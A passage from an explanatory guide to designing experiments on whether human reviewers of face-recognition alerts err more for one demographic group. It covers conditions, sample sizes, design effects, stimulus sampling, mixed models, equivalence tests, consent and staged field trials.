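The system-alone condition needs no participants, since researchers can calculate its results from the system's answers. They assign each participant at random to one of the other three conditions. Every participant judges faces from both groups, and each condition has equal numbers of participants from the two groups. All three conditions need some pairs that the system rejected. If every pair were an alert, participants would soon realise that the system's answer was always "match", and committing to an answer before seeing the system's would be pointless.

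The last factor is whether the system's false matches are split evenly between the two groups. If each participant sees ten false matches, five come from each group with the even system, while two come from group 1 and eight from group 2 with the uneven system. With three conditions, two groups of reviewers and two systems, there are 12 kinds of participant.

If both groups have the same number of true matches, a larger share of group 2's alerts will be false with the uneven system. A reviewer who senses this may become more sceptical of group 2's matches, which would reduce the inequality. This reaction is part of the answer to the outcome question, but an experiment on the reviewer question should keep the share of false matches equal in both groups. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the reaction for a difference in ability.

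Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, had every participant answer, see a label and answer again. This design shows how often people change their answers, but it can't show whether answering before seeing the label helps, because nobody saw the label from the start.

### What to record at a door and at a stadium

| | Office door | Stadium watch list |
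|---|---|---|
| People the reviewer checks | Those the system failed to match to an employee | Those the system matched to the list |
| Possible decisions | Let in, ask for an ID card, turn away | Let pass, ask for ID, call security |
| Harm to people who did nothing wrong | Employees have to show a card or stay outside | Innocent visitors have to show ID or deal with security |
| Security failure | A stranger gets in | A listed person gets through |

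Researchers should report ID requests separately from refusals and stops. If reviewers call security for 10% of the false matches in both groups but ask for ID in 20% of cases for group 1 and 40% for group 2, researchers who counted only stops would find no inequality. Asking for ID may be the right decision, so researchers should not count it as a face-matching error. In a simulation, each request should take up some of the participant's time, for instance by making the next person wait, because otherwise the easiest strategy is to ask everybody.

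For the watch list, researchers then multiply each group's wrongful acceptance rate by the system's false match rate for that group. Suppose reviewers accept 20% of 290 false matches in group 1 and 30% of 290 in group 2. The wrongful acceptance rate is then 1.5 times as high in group 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.0. If the system's false match rate is 5 times as high in group 2, the combined ratio is 7.5, with an interval from about 5.6 to 10. The true uncertainty is larger, because the system's ratio is also an estimate.

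Questions about whether participants noticed any unfairness have to come last, since asking earlier would prompt people to look for it. One question should have a right answer, such as how many of the system's wrong matches involved people from each group. Another can ask whether the system treated the groups fairly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why this second question has no agreed answer. Human oversight under the Act covers fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Researchers can still compare answers from participants who had the uneven system with answers from those who had the even one. If equal shares of each set of participants call the system unfair, they are not responding to its errors.

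### How many judgements the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between wrongful acceptance rates of 20% and 30%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it exists (the power), at the usual 5% significance level. *Statistical primer* gives this formula for the number of judgements in each face group, where p̄ is the average of the two rates:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

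n = [1.96 × √0.375 + 0.842 × √0.37]² / 0.1² = about 290

This assumes that every judgement is independent, as if each came from a different person looking at a different pair. In practice, one reviewer makes many judgements, and a reviewer who leans towards "same" will do so repeatedly. If each reviewer judges only one group's faces, the required number has to be multiplied by the design effect:

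design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of false matches each reviewer judges, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same reviewer. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20 when the clusters are groups of people, such as seminar classes. A pilot would have to estimate ρ for reviewers.

When each reviewer judges equal numbers from both groups, the adjustment lowers the number of judgements needed instead of raising it. A reviewer's tendency to answer "same" then raises the error rates for both groups and mostly cancels out of the difference between them. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show that the basic formula's result should be multiplied by 1 − ρ for such balanced comparisons. They derived this for patients grouped by hospital, but judgements are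 grouped by reviewer in the same way. The table shows how many reviewers the study needs if each judges ten false matches.

| Correlation (ρ) | Each reviewer judges ten from one group | Each reviewer judges five from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86 reviewers | 56 reviewers |
| 0.10 | 112 reviewers | 53 reviewers |
| 0.20 | 166 reviewers | 47 reviewers |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes the difference between the groups is the same for every reviewer. If some reviewers find group 2's faces much harder and others don't, the study needs more reviewers.

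Testing whether the system's answer changes a gap takes far more data than finding the gap. Suppose reviewers working alone have a gap of ten percentage points, and researchers want to know whether showing the answer removes it or doubles it. They now compare two differences, each with its own random error, using four cells (two face groups, with and without the answer). Adding up p(1 − p) over the four cells gives about 0.74:

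n per cell = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.74 / 0.1² = about 580

That makes about 2,320 judgements, four times as many as for the simple gap. If the answer changes the gap by only five points, the number quadruples again.

If each reviewer judges five false matches from each group, 116 reviewers are needed in each condition to get 580 judgements per cell. Researchers can also test whether advice strengthens the own-race effect by sorting the same judgements into own-group and other-group faces, which again gives 580 per cell.

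The uneven system needs about 56% more reviewers to reach the same precision, or roughly 180 per condition, because two judgements from one group and eight from the other are less informative than five from each. Testing all three conditions with both systems therefore takes about 900 people. Even 900 people are too few to test every combination of factors reliably, so researchers should name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

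### Why a few pairs of faces are not enough

Some look-alikes are much harder to tell apart than others. In Mueller and colleagues' pilot test of 160 pairs, average accuracy for each pair ranged from 23% to 97%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If false matches vary this much, a study with three pairs per group may find a large gap between groups simply because one group happened to get a deceptive pair.

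Adding reviewers can't make up for having too few pairs, because it only makes the measurements of those pairs more precise. The table shows the best possible chance of detecting a true ten-point gap, even with unlimited reviewers.

| False matches per face group | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 40 | 80% |
| 100 | 99% |

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains this ceiling and warns of the opposite error, finding differences that don't exist. Suppose 200 reviewers judge three false matches from each group, and the groups do not differ. An analysis that treats all 1,200 judgements as independent would still report a significant gap about 70% of the time. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers who use pictures of African American and White people rarely account for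 the choice of pictures.

Researchers can solve this by using many pairs and showing each reviewer only some of them. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that detecting small effects may take more than 100 items, and warns that judging many items can tire participants. Researchers could collect 100 false matches per group and give each reviewer five chosen at random from each group. Every pair should appear in all three conditions, so that its difficulty largely cancels out when researchers compare them.

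A mixed model can analyse these data without treating the judgements as independent. In a simple version, the log-odds that a reviewer accepts a false match are:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × face group + b₂ × advice + b₃ × (face group × advice) + reviewer effect + pair effect

The first four terms describe average differences, and b₃ is the change in the group difference when reviewers see the system's answer. The reviewer effect is how readily a particular person accepts matches, and the pair effect is how misleading a particular pair is. The model treats both as random draws from larger populations, so its conclusions can extend to other reviewers and other look-alikes. It should also let the group difference vary between reviewers and the effect of seeing the system's answer vary between pairs. Ng used a similar model that let the effect of a wrong label differ for each participant and each pair.

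Researchers still have to convert the results into percentages. Suppose reviewers working alone wrongly accept 10% of false matches in group 1 and 20% in group 2, and seeing the system's answer doubles the odds of acceptance in both groups. The rates rise to 18% and 33%. In the model, b₃ is zero, which would suggest that the system influences reviewers equally for both groups. But the gap between the groups' rates has grown from 10 to 15 percentage points, while the ratio between them has fallen from 2 to 1.8.

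Anyone repeating the experiment should use new faces as well as new reviewers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this because the original result could depend on peculiarities of the original pictures.

### How often false matches should appear

People who rarely see a false match may stop expecting one, so the share of false matches in the experiment should be close to the share in their real work. This can make the sessions very long, because when false matches are rare, it takes many decisions to include enough of them. The table is based on 12 seconds per decision, about as long as the airport officers took in Salehi and colleagues' experiment.

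| Share of cases that are false matches | Cases needed to meet ten | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 4 minutes |
| 5% | 200 | 40 minutes |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

If 5% of cases are false matches, a session of 200 cases could include ten false matches, 150 true matches and 40 pairs that the system rejected. At the £9 an hour that Mueller and colleagues paid, each person would earn £6, so 900 people would cost £5,400. About one alert in 200 from London's police cameras is false. To match that rate, each reviewer could see one false match in a session of 200 cases, but the study would then need ten times as many reviewers to collect the same number of judgements about false matches.

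On some watch lists, such as the one in Grother's casino example, nearly all alerts are false. Reviewers would see few true matches, so the experiment needs more cases to measure how many listed people they let through. A company that sells the same product to customers with mostly true alerts and customers with mostly false ones should test both situations, because reviewers may lean towards "same" in the first and "different" in the second.

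The experiment should begin with about 80 cases that contain no false matches, then spread the false matches unpredictably over the rest. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were already leaning towards answering "same" in the first 40 of the 160 pairs, and the shift levelled off about halfway through. If the false matches came early, the experiment would measure reviewers before their responses had stabilised.

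### When the experiment finds no difference

A small study will often find no statistically significant gap between groups even if reviewers are clearly worse with one group, so a non-significant result doesn't show that reviewers treat the groups alike. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a method that can support a claim of no meaningful difference.

Researchers first choose a threshold below which they would consider a gap negligible, for example five percentage points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a gap of −5 points and one against a gap of +5. If both are significant, they can rule out a gap of five points or more in either direction, at the chosen error rate. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

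Suppose reviewers wrongly accept about 20% of false matches in both groups, and a study finds a gap of one point. With 100 independent judgements per group, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to +10, so the study has settled nothing. With 1,100 per group, it runs from about −2 to +4, and the researchers can conclude that the gap is smaller than five points. They need about 1,100 for an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion when there is truly no gap:

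n = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² = about 1,100

This number also needs adjusting for repeated reviewers and repeated pairs.

Researchers should choose the largest inequality they will treat as negligible by considering the harm it would cause. If a system produces 200 false matches a year in each group, a gap of five percentage points in the share that lead to stops means ten more wrongful stops in one group. People who might be stopped should have a say in whether that is acceptable, and researchers should publish the limit before they collect any data. Where researchers have no practical or theoretical reason to choose a particular limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect, but this is a poor rule for a study of fairness because a company that paid for a smaller experiment could call a larger inequality negligible.

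A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the limit. With enough judgements, an experiment could show that reviewers are worse with group 2 by between one and three points, which is a real difference but smaller than the one the researchers had decided to worry about.

### Consent, training and pay

Researchers need to protect the people in the photographs as well as the participants. Edakoth and colleagues used pictures taken with informed consent and blacked out the faces of people who had not agreed to publication. Consent forms should therefore ask separately about using the picture in the experiment and printing it, and explain that strangers may judge whether the person is on a watch list. Photographs from social media are cheaper, but people who post pictures of themselves have not agreed to be presented as suspects. Participants and the people in the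 pictures should describe their own race and gender, so that researchers don't have to guess from appearance.

Every reviewer should get the same short training, with practice pairs from both groups and feedback on their answers. The feedback should stop when the main task begins, because guards and shop staff seldom learn whether they were right. Researchers can avoid deceiving participants by using the system's real answers and stating its real accuracy.

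Researchers can use bonuses to imitate the consequences of mistakes at work. If participants lose four points for missing a listed person and one point for stopping an innocent one, those who want to lose as few points as possible should stop anyone with more than a 20% chance of being on the list. With equal penalties, the cut-off rises to 50%. The penalties must be the same for both face groups, and researchers should test more than one set because nobody knows exactly how a guard weighs these errors. Mueller and colleagues doubt that even cash rewards can reproduce the pressure of national security work.

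Before the task, participants should explain in a short quiz how each decision affects the person in the picture. The task should include a few pairs that anyone paying attention would judge correctly. Mueller and colleagues used a pair of pictures of King Charles III and a pair showing the politician Rishi Sunak and the actor Kunal Nayyar, and excluded anyone who got both pairs wrong. These pairs should include faces from both groups.

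Researchers need to test the checks they use to exclude participants in advance. In Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the planned rule would have excluded 128 of 149 participants, so the researchers kept everyone. An exclusion rule should depend on whether participants understand the task, not on how well they match faces. Reporting the results with and without the excluded participants would show whether the rule made human review look better than it is.

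### From volunteers to real entrances

The first stage is a simulation, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend. It can use members of the public, who are easy to recruit in large numbers. The second stage should repeat the main comparisons with guards, shop staff or police officers, using the same pairs and screens.

Professionals may differ from the public mainly when the system is right. Ng compared 28 professionals, most of them facial examiners, with 28 other people of the same age and gender. When the system's label was right, the professionals judged 95% of pairs correctly and the others judged 88% correctly. When it was wrong, the professionals scored 72% and the others 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the 56 participants were White, so the study could not test the own-race effect. If 60 professionals each judged five false matches from each demographic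 group, they would provide 300 judgements per group. That is enough to look for a ten-point gap between groups, but not to test whether the system's advice changes the gap.

The third stage is a silent trial at a real entrance. The system scans people who have agreed to take part, and reviewers record what they would do, but nobody acts on their decisions. At an office, employees get in with their badges as usual, and the badges show who they are. At a stadium, some volunteers can be on a mock watch list while others are visitors who aren't on it, and they all use a gate that other people can avoid. Because researchers know who each participant is, they can tell which matches are false, including those that the reviewers reject.

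Silent trials use real cameras and real lighting, but they are slow. In an office with 1,000 entries a day and a false non-match rate of 0.3%, the system wrongly refuses three employees a day. Collecting 290 cases from each of two equally large groups would take almost 200 working days. Reviewers also know that their decisions have no consequences, so they may be less careful than usual, or quicker to call for a stop.

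A live trial should begin only if reviewers in the silent trial reject most false matches in every group. It could compare ways of presenting the system's answer, for instance by randomly choosing each day whether reviewers see it immediately or only after recording their own judgement. An independent monitor should check every stop and have the power to end the trial if wrongful stops in any group exceed a limit the organisers published in advance.
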